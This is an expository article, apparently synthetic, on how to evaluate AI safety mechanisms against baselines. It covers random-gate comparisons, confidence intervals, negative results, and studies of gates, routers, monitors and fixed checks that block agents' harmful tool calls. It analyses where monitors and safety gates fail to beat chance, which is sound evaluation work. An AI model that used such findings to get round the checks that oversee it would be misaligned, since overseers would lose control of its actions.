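# Reporting where AI safety mechanisms work and where they fail to beat simple baselines

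## What a baseline is and what counts as a negative result

AI safety researchers build tools to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some tools screen the requests that reach a model. Some check the actions of an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using software such as a browser or a command line. Others change a model's internal workings or help people search a model for hidden flaws. A mechanism is any such tool that researchers propose and test in a paper, and a baseline is the alternative they compare it against.

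One common mechanism is a gate, a component that decides case by case whether to admit something, block it, or pass it to a stronger model or a person. Suppose a gate stops 22% of an agent's harmful actions. That number alone doesn't show whether the gate is good. It looks poor if the gate also blocks a large share of the harmless actions, or if a one-line instruction to the agent would have prevented half the harm with no drawbacks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends baselines because they show whether a score of 10% on a test is strong or poor. The guide adds that the baselines need to be statistically robust.

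### The ladder of baselines

Some baselines are harder to beat than others, and each comparison answers a different question. Doing nothing, always intervening and intervening at random are trivial baselines because they use no information about the case at hand. A simple method that uses that information is a stronger baseline, and the strongest is the best competing method known.

Comparing a mechanism with doing nothing shows whether it has any effect and what drawbacks it has. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a guard that limits what an agent's add-on skills may do. Over 124 runs on harmless tasks, agents succeeded 87.1% of the time without the guard and 80.6% with it, or about eight fewer tasks. If the paper had reported only the runs with the guard, a reader would have assumed that 80.6% was the agents' normal success rate. The guard did not lower one agent's success rate, but it noticeably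 lowered that of another agent that was much more capable to begin with.

Intervening always is the opposite extreme. A gate that blocks every action stops all the harmful ones, so a mechanism has to show that its attempt to tell cases apart is worth something. This sounds like an easy test, but it isn't always. Medicine has a worked-out method for it, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain with prostate biopsies. They compare every diagnostic test with "intervention for all" and "intervention for none", since both are often reasonable policies. The measure is net benefit:

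net benefit = true positives − w × false positives

Here w is the harm of one needless intervention as a fraction of the harm of one missed case. In their invented example, 10 of every 100 men have a dangerous cancer. A test catches 4 of the 10 and sends 9 healthy men to a needless biopsy, while a biopsy for everyone catches all 10 but is needless for the other 90. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the test scores 4 − 9/9 = 3 and biopsy for all scores 10 − 90/9 = 0, so the test is better. If a missed cancer is 49 times as bad, the same test scores about 3.8 and biopsy for all scores about 8.2, so biopsy for all is better. Similarly, whether a gate on an agent's actions beats blocking everything depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a lost harmless one.

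Comparing a mechanism with random intervention shows whether it picks the right cases or merely intervenes often. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) argue that a filter should be compared with a random gate that admits the same number of items. Such trivial baselines take almost no effort to run. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes one, *DummyClassifier*, which ignores its input when making predictions.

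A simple baseline is an established method that needs few resources but still uses information from the case, such as a prompt or a count of certain words. Comparing the mechanism with it shows whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) studies when a model should accept its first answer and when it should check or repair it. The paper includes a "cheap gate" that uses only surface facts such as the answer's length and format, how much text the model produced, and whether it finished. The paper argues that a large learned gate is unlikely to be worth running if it cannot beat this one by a meaningful margin.

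The comparison with the best published rival interests other researchers most, because it shows whether the mechanism advances the field. It is also the easiest comparison to read too much into. A mechanism can beat that rival and still do worse than no mechanism at all, if the rival does even worse. A paper that reports only this comparison therefore leaves open whether the mechanism is better than something simpler or nothing.

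Baselines can also be used to check the test itself. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests agents whose access rights let them see only some of the relevant documents. It includes several deliberately simple strategies, one of which always answers from whatever it can see and never mentions that its evidence is incomplete. That strategy fails badly in all three groups of tasks. If it had scored well, the benchmark would only have been measuring how good an answer looks, and a mechanism's high score would have meant little.

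### Five findings with one name

Researchers call it a negative result when a mechanism fails to beat its baseline. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper on machine learning in general, defines the term formally. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. The result is negative when researchers cannot reject that assumption based on the data.

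This definition covers very different situations, from a method that is clearly worse than its baseline to an excellent method tested on only thirty cases. For this reason, tairc calls the label imprecise in *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* and warns that publishing all such findings under one heading would make the results unclear in a new way. Five kinds of finding need separate names. The examples are invented, and all concern a detector of harmful requests with a keyword list as its baseline.

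| Finding | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Worse than the baseline | The detector catches 60% of harmful requests and the keyword list 75%, on enough requests to rule out luck. |
| Shown to be equal to the baseline | On 20,000 requests the two differ by 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, and the team had said beforehand that less than 2 points would not matter. |
| Too imprecise to tell | On 40 requests the detector leads by 5 points, give or take 20. |
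| Failed replication | One team reports a 15-point lead; a second team tests the same claim on new data and finds none. |
| Success in some settings only | The detector beats the keyword list in English and trails it in Swahili. |

For someone choosing a detector, the first finding is a reason to use the keyword list, and so is the second if the list is cheaper. The third reflects the experiment more than the detector, so it is a reason to run a bigger test.

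A failed replication doesn't necessarily show that the original finding was wrong. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about an earlier claim. They say an unsuccessful replication indicates that the finding may hold under narrower conditions than people had recognised. If a claim about a detector fails to replicate, the first team may have been wrong, or the detector may work only on data like theirs, in which case the finding is a success in some settings.

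All five differ from an invalid result, a term tairc uses only for a test whose method, data or code is too weak to support any conclusion. For example, if a bug switches the detector off for half the run, the results can't show whether the detector works.

### Telling a difference from luck

Every test uses a limited number of cases, and a different batch would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual calculation for AI tests, which treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. For a score p on n independent questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A gate that stops 22% of 100 harmful actions has an interval of roughly 14% to 30%. With the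 same score on 1,000 actions, the interval is about 19% to 25%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the procedure many times and its assumptions held, 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

Those assumptions often fail. Related questions, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which standard errors from typical testing pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. The interval also depends on what the score is meant to represent. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval is wider for the population,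 and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population.

A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the mechanism made no difference and every other assumption of the analysis held. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list 25 common misreadings of such statistics in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The first is to read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the mechanism makes no difference. This is wrong because the calculation already assumes that the mechanism makes no difference.

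A paired comparison tests the mechanism and the baseline on the same cases and compares their results case by case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) likens this to giving two students the same exam. A ten-point gap between them means more than it would if they had taken different years' exams, one of which may have been easier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem as well lowers it to 2 to 4.

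The last tool is a correction for running many tests. A team that runs twenty comparisons of things that do not differ should expect about one significant result by luck, so the threshold for significance has to get stricter as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

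*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a test in which each task on an agent benchmark ran three times with a gate and three times without it. For each task, the researchers subtracted one count of successes from the other. They then randomly flipped the signs of these differences 20,000 times to see how large a total chance alone would produce. In one comparison, 21 pairs of runs succeeded only without the gate and 14 only with it. The p-value was 0.353, meaning that a gate with no effect would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Correcting for the study's eight tests raised the p-value to 1.000, and none of the eight showed a significant effect.

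The gate belongs under "too imprecise to tell", because a count of 21 against 14 could arise if the gate did nothing or if it did moderate harm. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* notes that a non-significant result may reflect a true absence of effect, a real effect that the study was too small to detect, or something ambiguous. In two runs they examined closely, the researchers also found a defect in how they had built the gate that could produce such a pattern, so the result is weak evidence about gates in general.

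Researchers very often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that there was no effect, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. Showing that two things are equal for practical purposes takes a different test, which checks whether any remaining difference falls within the range that *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* calls "practically irrelevant".

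### Looking inside a model

Several of the mechanisms that researchers have compared with baselines work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. Many of these mechanisms rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the idea that concepts such as sentiment or honesty correspond to directions in the space of activations.

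A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds one such direction. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit one weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) points out that this is only a correlation, and the information may not affect the model's behaviour.

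A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and then to rebuild the activation from them. *EasySteer* (2025) gives the equations for both steps. According to *SLAM* (2026), researchers use SAEs because single neurons mix many features (a view that some now dispute), while SAE features often match concepts that a person can name.

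A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Researchers commonly take the average activation over prompts that show a trait, subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite, and add a multiple of the difference. They can also take the direction from a single SAE feature.

An out-of-distribution test uses data of a different kind from the training data. Such tests matter because, as Karl and colleagues note, benchmark test sets are often random samples from the training domain, while the data a method is used on often differ. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, trained a small model to spot unsafe behaviour without showing it any written policies, then tested whether it could judge an agent's actions against policies it had never seen.

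## Gates compared with random gating at the same rate

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and a gate blocks 200. Blocking 200 actions at random would catch a fifth of the harmful ones, or 10, on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 800/999), or about 2.8. If the gate catches 11, or 22%, that doesn't show that it beats random gating, which would catch at least 11 about four times in ten. If it catches 30, the result is more than seven standard deviations above the random average, and chance can't plausibly explain it.

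The lottery is a budget-matched random gate, meaning a gate that intervenes as often as the one under test but picks the cases by chance. Its performance follows from simple arithmetic. Say there are N actions, H of them harmful, and the gate blocks a share r of all actions. A random gate treats harmful and harmless actions alike, so on average it blocks rN actions and catches rH harmful ones. Recall is the share of harmful actions that a gate blocks, and precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful:

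recall = rH / H = r

precision = rH / rN = H / N

A random gate's recall equals its blocking rate, and its precision equals the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. In the example these are 20% and 5%. The gate that catches 30 harmful actions has a recall of 60% and a precision of 15%, each three times the random gate's. It also blocks 170 harmless actions, so it may still not be worth using.

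Calculating a random gate's score is valid only if blocking one action leaves the agent's other actions unchanged. If a blocked agent tries another route, researchers have to run the random gate live.

### Seeing less and seeing better

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of a gate that filters evidence would also come from a random gate. In the medical AI systems they study, a model called the Solver answers from a scan or a written question, with help from outside tools that outline parts of the eye, write reports on X-rays or fetch passages from medical texts. Each tool's finding goes on a "card" with the material behind it. A second model, the Checker, sees the scan or question and the cards, but not the Solver's reasoning, and decides which cards the Solver may read. The filter is useful because the Solver can't ignore a bad card. When the Solver was given every card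 in a glaucoma test, 178 of 400 cases that it had answered correctly became wrong.

They measure how much a set of cards A helps on a case x by how far it raises the probability q that the Solver gives to the correct answer y:

v(A) = log q(y | x, A) − log q(y | x)

A positive value means that the cards help and a negative one that they mislead. Write I(gate) for the average of v over all cases when a given gate picks the cards. The gate's total gain over admitting every card is then

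I(gate) − I(all) = [I(random) − I(all)] + [I(gate) − I(random)]

where "random" is a gate that admits the same number of cards in each case but draws them by chance. This holds for any gate, since it only subtracts and adds back the same quantity. The first bracket is the budget term, the gain from letting the Solver see less. The second is the selection term, the gain from which cards the gate admits.

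The selection term also has a formula. Suppose the pool holds K cards and card c alone is worth v(c). Let a(c) be 1 if the gate admits the card and 0 if it doesn't. If the cards' effects simply add up, the gate's choice is worth the sum of a(c)v(c). A random gate that admits the same number is worth that number times the average v(c). Subtracting one from the other gives K times the covariance between a and v across the pool, and averaging over cases gives

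selection term ≈ average of K · Cov(a, v)

The covariance is positive when the gate tends to admit the cards that help. The gate doesn't need to estimate how much each card helps, as long as it tends to rank helpful cards above misleading ones. The formula is exact when a gate admits no card, one card or all of them. Otherwise it omits interactions between admitted cards.

In a hypothetical example, three cards are worth 0.4, 0.1 and −0.8. Admitting all three gives −0.3 if their effects are additive. Admitting one at random gives −0.1 on average, so the budget term is 0.2. A gate that admits only the best card gives 0.4, so the selection term is 0.5 and the total gain over admitting all three is 0.7.

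Suppose three cards are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and a gate admits the best two. It gets 0.9, the same as admitting all three, so its total gain is zero because the card it dropped was worth nothing. Two cards drawn at random would give 0.6 on average, so the budget term is −0.3 and the selection term is +0.3.

The real results include examples close to each case. Zhang and colleagues kept the Solver and the cards the same and changed only which cards got through. The scores for glaucoma and chest X-rays are balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on sick patients and accuracy on healthy patients. The last column is ordinary accuracy, averaged over three sets of medical exam questions.

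| Cards the Solver sees | Glaucoma | Chest X-rays | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| Random, same number per case | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| Only those the Checker rejected | 65.9% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| Only those the Checker admitted | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

On glaucoma, the Checker's selection beats random cards by 9.3 points, and random cards beat all cards by only 1 point, so almost the whole gain comes from which cards the Checker selects. On chest X-rays, the Checker leads random cards by 3.4 points but leads all cards by only 1.6. Most of the X-ray cards are useful, so admitting fewer at random lowers the score by 1.8 points, and the Checker's selection has to make up that loss before it can improve on using all cards. The medical questions show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a lead of 0.5 points over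 all cards and 1 point over random cards. All of the Checker's leads in the table are statistically significant.

On chest X-rays, the Solver does almost 10 points worse with the rejected cards than with no cards, as expected if the Checker rejects misleading ones. On glaucoma, the rejected cards unexpectedly do slightly better than random cards. The two conditions admit different numbers of cards, so the comparison isn't matched, but the result suggests that not every rejected card was harmful.

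A test of the formula provides better evidence that the selection is real. Zhang and colleagues measured the value of single cards, used it to predict the selection terms of other gates, and compared the predictions with the measured results. The rank correlation was 0.86 over 483 gates on glaucoma and 0.75 over 335 gates on chest X-rays.

The split also identifies gates that cannot have a selection term. A gate that drops cards by position, cuts the text at a fixed length, or decides from the Solver's confidence does not use the cards' content. If the cards are in random order, its choice is a random draw. It may still improve accuracy, but all of the improvement comes from the budget term.

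### Random gates in routing studies

Many gates exist to save money. A cheap model handles most cases, and the gate passes, or "escalates", the rest to an expensive one. A random gate is a natural comparison here too, because sending more cases to a better model usually helps, however the gate picks them.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested such a gate on judging whether a document supports a claim, a task that guards against made-up statements. The cheap model, Jev, returns a verdict and a probability but no text, and costs about $0.05 per 1,000 claims, compared with $8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gate keeps Jev's verdict when Jev is confident and otherwise uses Astra's. On 495 human-labelled claims, the gate scored 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, while Astra alone scored 73.8%.

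That is the same accuracy for a third of the price, but it doesn't show that the gate succeeded, because escalating 30.9% of the claims at random cost $2.81 and scored 73.4%. The gap between random escalation and Astra was −0.47 points, with a 95% interval from −5.44 to 4.41, so the data show no clear difference in accuracy between random escalation and the frontier model.

Jev alone scores 73.3%, half a point from Astra's score. Random escalation between two models scores somewhere between them on average, so almost any gate would appear to match Astra here. Matching Astra is therefore no evidence that the gate chose well what to escalate.

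The direct comparison with random escalation is more informative but inconclusive. The confidence gate beat random escalation by 0.65 to 2.51 points at all six escalation rates that Do Rosario and Atef tried, but only one of those leads fell outside the range that random draws produced. The leads are also inflated, because Do Rosario and Atef chose the gate's thresholds on the same claims they used to score it, whereas a random gate has no threshold to tune. When they chose the threshold on one part of the data and scored the gate on another, its best result fell by 1.72 points, a drop larger than five of the six leads.

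Overall accuracy also hides the most important error here, approving a claim that the document doesn't support. Jev approves 23.2% of such claims and Astra 14.1%. A random gate's rate moves linearly from Jev's to Astra's as it escalates more claims. At 64.8% escalation, it would approve about 17.3% of the unsupported claims, or 34 out of 198. The confidence gate approved 27 at that rate. At 30.9% escalation, the difference is only about two claims. The gate may select better on dangerous errors than the accuracy scores suggest, though these figures share the tuning problem.

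*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger lead over random gating. In its system, a small open model does computer tasks, such as editing a document or changing a setting, and can hand over to Claude Opus 5. LEASH compares the small model's activations with those from that model's past successes and failures. If they look more like the failures, Opus takes over, either at the start or partway through. The test used 262 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark.

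| Small model | Alone | Random handover | LEASH | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 7.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 11.9 points |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 10.6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 6.6 points |

The random gate alone accounts for more than half of the improvement for three of the four models. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, success rises by 36 points under LEASH and by 24 points when the same share of tasks goes to Opus at random. If LEASH were compared only with the small model, all 36 points would appear to come from the gate.

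Part of the remaining lead also comes from Shadow rather than selection. Shadow is a LEASH component in which the small model keeps watching after the handover and can make Opus reconsider a step. Without it, the Qwen3.5 system succeeded on 67.9% of tasks, and its lead over the random gate fell from 11.9 points to 6.2. The result still favours the gate, and the direction is the same for all four models. Giving the random gate a Shadow too would isolate the effect of selection.

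Some gates decide whether to do the work at all. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that load "skills", packages of instructions and code, before starting a task. A search step picks a bundle of skills, and a gate named RADEG predicts whether running the agent with that bundle will earn any reward. The researchers recorded 288 runs on 72 tasks and asked how much of the total reward each gate would keep if it could allow only a fraction of the runs.

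| Share of runs allowed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADEG | 40% | 61% | 73% | 87% |
| Random | 19% | 41% | 61% | 77% |
| Search relevance score | 15% | 40% | 57% | 81% |
| Perfect foresight | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RADEG's lead over random gating shrinks from 21 points to 10 as the budget grows. It must shrink eventually, because at 100% every gate runs everything and keeps all the reward. The share of the possible lead that RADEG captures is a fairer measure. A gate with perfect foresight would beat random gating by 46 points at the smallest budget and 23 at the largest. RADEG gets a little under half of that lead at both, and about a third in between. Reporting only a large budget can make a good gate look useless, while reporting only a small one exaggerates what a user with a larger budget would gain.

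The relevance score is an obvious alternative because the search step has already calculated it, but it does worse than random gating at three of the four budgets. The deficits are small, and when He and colleagues shuffled the rewards 10,000 times, the score's ability to rank good runs above bad ones fell within the range produced by chance. So relevance is probably uninformative here rather than harmful. Without the random row, readers would see a plausible heuristic that keeps 57% of the reward with 60% of the runs, and might conclude that it helps.

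Much of RADEG's lead over random gating may depend on information that the gate wouldn't have in real use. The gate keeps learning during the test, and the test gave it the reward of every run, including the runs it had chosen to skip. In real use, the reward of a skipped run is unknown. He et al. measured how well the gate ranks runs on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.75 with full feedback and 0.56 when it saw rewards only for the runs it chose. A version that didn't learn during the test scored 0.52.

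### What to hold equal

"The same rate" can mean several things, and the choice can change the result.

A comparison between gates should at least give each the same number of interventions. Giving every method the same threshold doesn't achieve this, because methods use their scores differently. At a threshold of 0.5 in He and colleagues' study, gating by relevance score kept 51% of the reward and random gating kept 30%. But relevance gating also ran 54% of the jobs, compared with 29% for random gating, so it earned slightly less reward per run.

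A gate may cost more than random gating even when both hand over the same number of tasks, since the gate may pick tasks that are expensive to handle. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, LEASH costs $0.41 per task and random gating costs $0.38. When Wang and colleagues matched the two on cost instead of on the number of handovers, LEASH's lead fell from 11.9 points to about 9. The cost comparison is more useful to a buyer, but matching on handovers is a better test of whether the gate identifies hard tasks.

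A study of biology questions shows how much the choice of random gate can matter. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (Tariq and Guinan, 2026) tested a learned gate that passed questions from Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, based on Haiku's response. Haiku alone answered 85 of 144 questions correctly, and Haiku with the gate answered 87. Before collecting the answers, Tariq and Guinan had chosen to compare the gate with a random mixture that sends 95% of questions to Haiku and 5% to Luna, which had an expected score of 85.05. The gate beat this mixture by 1.35 percentage points, with an interval from −0.14 to 3.47.

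The learned gate escalated only four questions, and Haiku had declined or refused to answer each of them. Haiku left 16 questions unanswered in total. A stricter comparison, added after the results were known, picked questions to escalate at random from those 16. At the same cost as the learned gate, its expected score was 86.14, less than one answer below the gate's score.

Matching on the number of escalations narrows the gap further. Escalating all 16 unanswered questions gains seven correct answers, so escalating four of them at random gains 1.75 on average, for a score of 86.75. Escalating four questions at random from the whole set would gain almost nothing, because Luna alone scores only 86. Nearly all of the learned gate's small advantage therefore comes from escalating questions Haiku hadn't answered, which requires no learning. A plain rule that escalated every unanswered question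 scored 92, though it went about 5% over the spending limit.

Tariq and Guinan call this comparison retrospective. It deserves some caution because they designed it after seeing the results and could have chosen one that favored their method. That worry is weaker than usual because the comparison made their method look less impressive. The differences of one or two answers are too small to show whether the learned gate picks better than chance among the unanswered questions.

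The same issue arises with types of task. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 actions are shell commands, and these include 30 of the 50 harmful actions. A gate that blocks every shell command and nothing else catches 30 harmful actions, while a random gate that blocks 200 of the 1,000 actions catches 10 on average. If the random gate has to block the same share of each type, it also blocks all 200 shell commands and catches 30. The overall comparison correctly shows that the gate beats chance, but the comparison within types shows that the gate only separates shell commands from other actions, which a one-line rule could do.

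Pooling can also hide types of task where a gate doesn't help. Bacellar (2026), in *Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval*, tested a gate that decides when a search system can skip its most compute-intensive step, in which a language model reorders the results. The test covered three sets of questions and three cutoffs (whether the needed passage is in the top 1, 5 or 10 results). In each of the nine combinations, the random gate had the same skip rate as the learned one. In the combination where reordering helps most, the learned gate lost 2.4 points of coverage and the random gate lost 11.1. On the HotpotQA questions with a cutoff of five, the learned gate lost 0.2 points and the random gate lost none. The search finds the passage 95% of the time in that combination without reordering, so a gate has little to select.

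Averaged over the nine combinations, the learned gate skips 51% of the calls and loses 1.2 points, while a random gate with the same skip rate in each combination loses 3.2. A random gate's loss grows in proportion to its skip rate, so Bacellar's figures imply that skipping 51% of the calls at random in every combination would lose about 5 points, which would raise the learned gate's lead from 2 points to nearly 4. Almost half of that larger lead would come from skipping more calls in the combinations where skipping is safe, and a fixed setting for each combination could achieve much of that.

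The learned gate's skips lost the right passage for 190 queries and gained it for 136 others. This matters to users, but the averages show only the net effect. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gate skipped 73% of calls without loss. Bacellar withdrew that figure after a reviewer found, among other errors, that the substitute for reordering used the correct answer in three combinations. A random gate with the same substitute would have had the same advantage, so testing one would have shown how much of the saving didn't depend on the learned gate.

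The strictest option is to match within each case, as Zhang and colleagues do when their random gate admits as many cards for each patient as the real gate does. This removes any advantage from identifying difficult patients and leaves only the choice among one patient's cards. However, it can hide real skill. For example, a gate might show every card for blurry scans, where the Solver needs help, and none for clear ones. A random gate matched within each case would do the same, so the selection term would be zero and the whole benefit would be counted in the budget term, even though the gate made a good decision about every patient. Matching within cases is also uninformative for a gate that makes one yes-or-no decision per case, because the random gate would always make the same decision.

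When an agent works over many steps, a comparison with random gating should also account for the timing of handovers. Wang and colleagues shuffled this timing in the tasks that LEASH hands over most often. Success fell from 64.6% to 60.4% and the cost per task rose from $0.67 to $0.79, which suggests that the timing of a handover matters as well as the choice of task.

A similar test of warnings had a different result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a system that warns an agent when a tool appears to have failed without reporting an error. In a placebo version, the agent received an identical warning, but at the next suitable step after the one that triggered it. Each version ran on 57 multi-step jobs with each of two models. The agents finished 16 and 17 jobs when the warning came at the step that triggered it, and 17 and 15 when it was delayed. The combined difference was 0.9 points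 in favour of the undelayed warning, with an interval from −4.4 to 6.1. Warning the agent every time raised completion by 14 and 21 points over no warnings, more than either selective version did. There is no sign in these results that the detector's choice of moment helped, though the interval allows for a modest benefit. Agents seem to do better when they simply get more reminders to be careful.

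## Rules and checks on what agents may do

An agent that handles airline bookings has to follow the airline's rules, such as which tickets a customer may cancel. Developers can write such a rule into the prompt, the text a model reads before it starts work, and rely on the model to follow it. Or they can put a fixed check between the model and its tools. When the agent proposes a tool call such as a cancellation, ordinary program code looks up the booking and either allows the call or refuses it and returns the reason to the agent. A fixed check is a gate, but it applies a hand-written rule, whereas the gates in the previous section mostly relied on a model's judgement or a learned score.

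A long written procedure might work no better than one sentence of advice. A fixed check might work no better than a line in the prompt, or than refusing the same number of actions at random.

### Long procedures and a single sentence

In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested the effect of adding a written procedure to an agent's prompt. The procedure is about 5,200 characters long, sets out a cycle of work and lists nine kinds of decision that the agent must leave to people. They used CHI-Bench, a benchmark of 75 healthcare office tasks split equally among prior authorization (asking an insurer to approve a treatment), utilization management (deciding such requests for the insurer) and care management (following up with patients). A task passes only if the final records meet every requirement, but each attempt also gets a partial score between 0 and 1. The table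 shows how the average partial score changed when the procedure was added.

| Model | Prior authorization | Utilization management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.056 | −0.248 | no usable result |
| Kimi 2.7-code | +0.056 | −0.021 | −0.188 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +0.014 | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | −0.114 | +0.077 | not in this comparison |
| Gemma (4B) | +0.005 | 0.000 | not in this comparison |

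The procedure did best on prior authorization. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 6 of 25 tasks without it and 10 with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each went from 3 to 8 and still passed every task they had passed without it, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06 for each model. But GPT-5.6-sol stayed at 7, Claude Fable 5 fell from 5 to 4, and Kimi 2.6 fell from 6 to 4. On the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average partial score over 73 tasks rose from 0.330 to 0.333.

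Johnson and Naimi explain this pattern by "spare capacity". Following the procedure while doing the task leaves a weak model with less capacity for the task itself, while a strong model can handle both. This fits Qwen3.6, which fell from a perfect score to 0.10 on one task. It fits Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol less well, since both are strong models and neither gained. For such cases they add a second explanation, that some models follow a tool's recommendation even when the file contains a reason to override it. Almost any result would fit one of these two explanations, and they leave a direct test of capacity to future work. A filler text as long as the instructions would separate the effect of length from the effect of the instructions, but none of the variants they list uses one.

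Agents often changed a record without checking that the change had been saved, so Johnson and Naimi added one sentence telling the agent to re-read everything it wrote. Their best-known finding comes from comparing this sentence with the full procedure on 20 tasks with Qwen3.6.

| Added to the prompt | Tasks passed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 20 | 0.431 |
| Full procedure | 1 of 20 | 0.393 |
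| Procedure cut to about 1,200 characters | 2 of 20 | 0.478 |
| One sentence on checking writes | 4 of 20 | 0.590 |

According to the paper's abstract, the sentence "doubles task success", but the increase was from two successes in 20 tasks to four. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split six successes at least this unevenly between two groups of 20, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.66. That test ignores that both versions ran on the same tasks, but an exact paired test would give p = 0.5 even if the sentence gained two tasks and lost none. Johnson and Naimi report a p-value of about 0.75 from their own paired test and call the doubling descriptive. Detecting a true rise from 10% to 20% with 80% probability would take roughly 200 tasks in each group.

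The claim that one sentence beats the full procedure has the same problem. Four passes against one gives a Fisher p-value of about 0.34, and 20 tasks are too few to tell which text is better. The sentence is easy to add, so a developer could reasonably try it anyway. An earlier gain of two tasks in the same study did not recur in a larger test. On six care-management tasks, the full procedure raised Opus 4.8 from two passes to four. When Johnson and Naimi ran a larger set on other models, GPT-5.6-sol fell from six passes to two out of 24, and they now describe the six-task result as "small-sample optimism".

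Johnson and Naimi got larger gains by giving the agent a specification for each case, drawn from that case's own policy and from published standards. Opus 4.8 then passed 17 of 25 prior-authorization tasks in single attempts, compared with 10 under the general procedure. The paper's headline figure of 84% comes from selecting among five attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 40% reported beside it. Johnson and Naimi had refined the specifications by studying failures on the same 25 tasks, so some of the gain could come from fitting the specifications to those tasks. When they checked this by removing the case-specific facts and keeping the general advice, Opus passed 12 tasks.

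They conclude that the general advice carries over, because the interval around 12 of 25 starts at 30%, above the 24% that Opus scored with no procedure. This treats the 24% as exact, although it also comes from 25 tasks and has an interval of 12% to 43%. Comparing 12 passes with 6 gives p ≈ 0.14. The advice may well help, but new tasks would be a much better test.

### Fixed checks before a tool call

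With a fixed check, the agent doesn't have to remember the rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such checks on the airline part of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. As a result, 78% of the failures in the study left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

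The checks block cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini attempted each of 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without. It succeeded in 42.0% of runs with the checks and 29.6% without them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (interval 4.0 to 21.2). Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task and found a gain of 12.3 points (interval 4.1 to 21.3).

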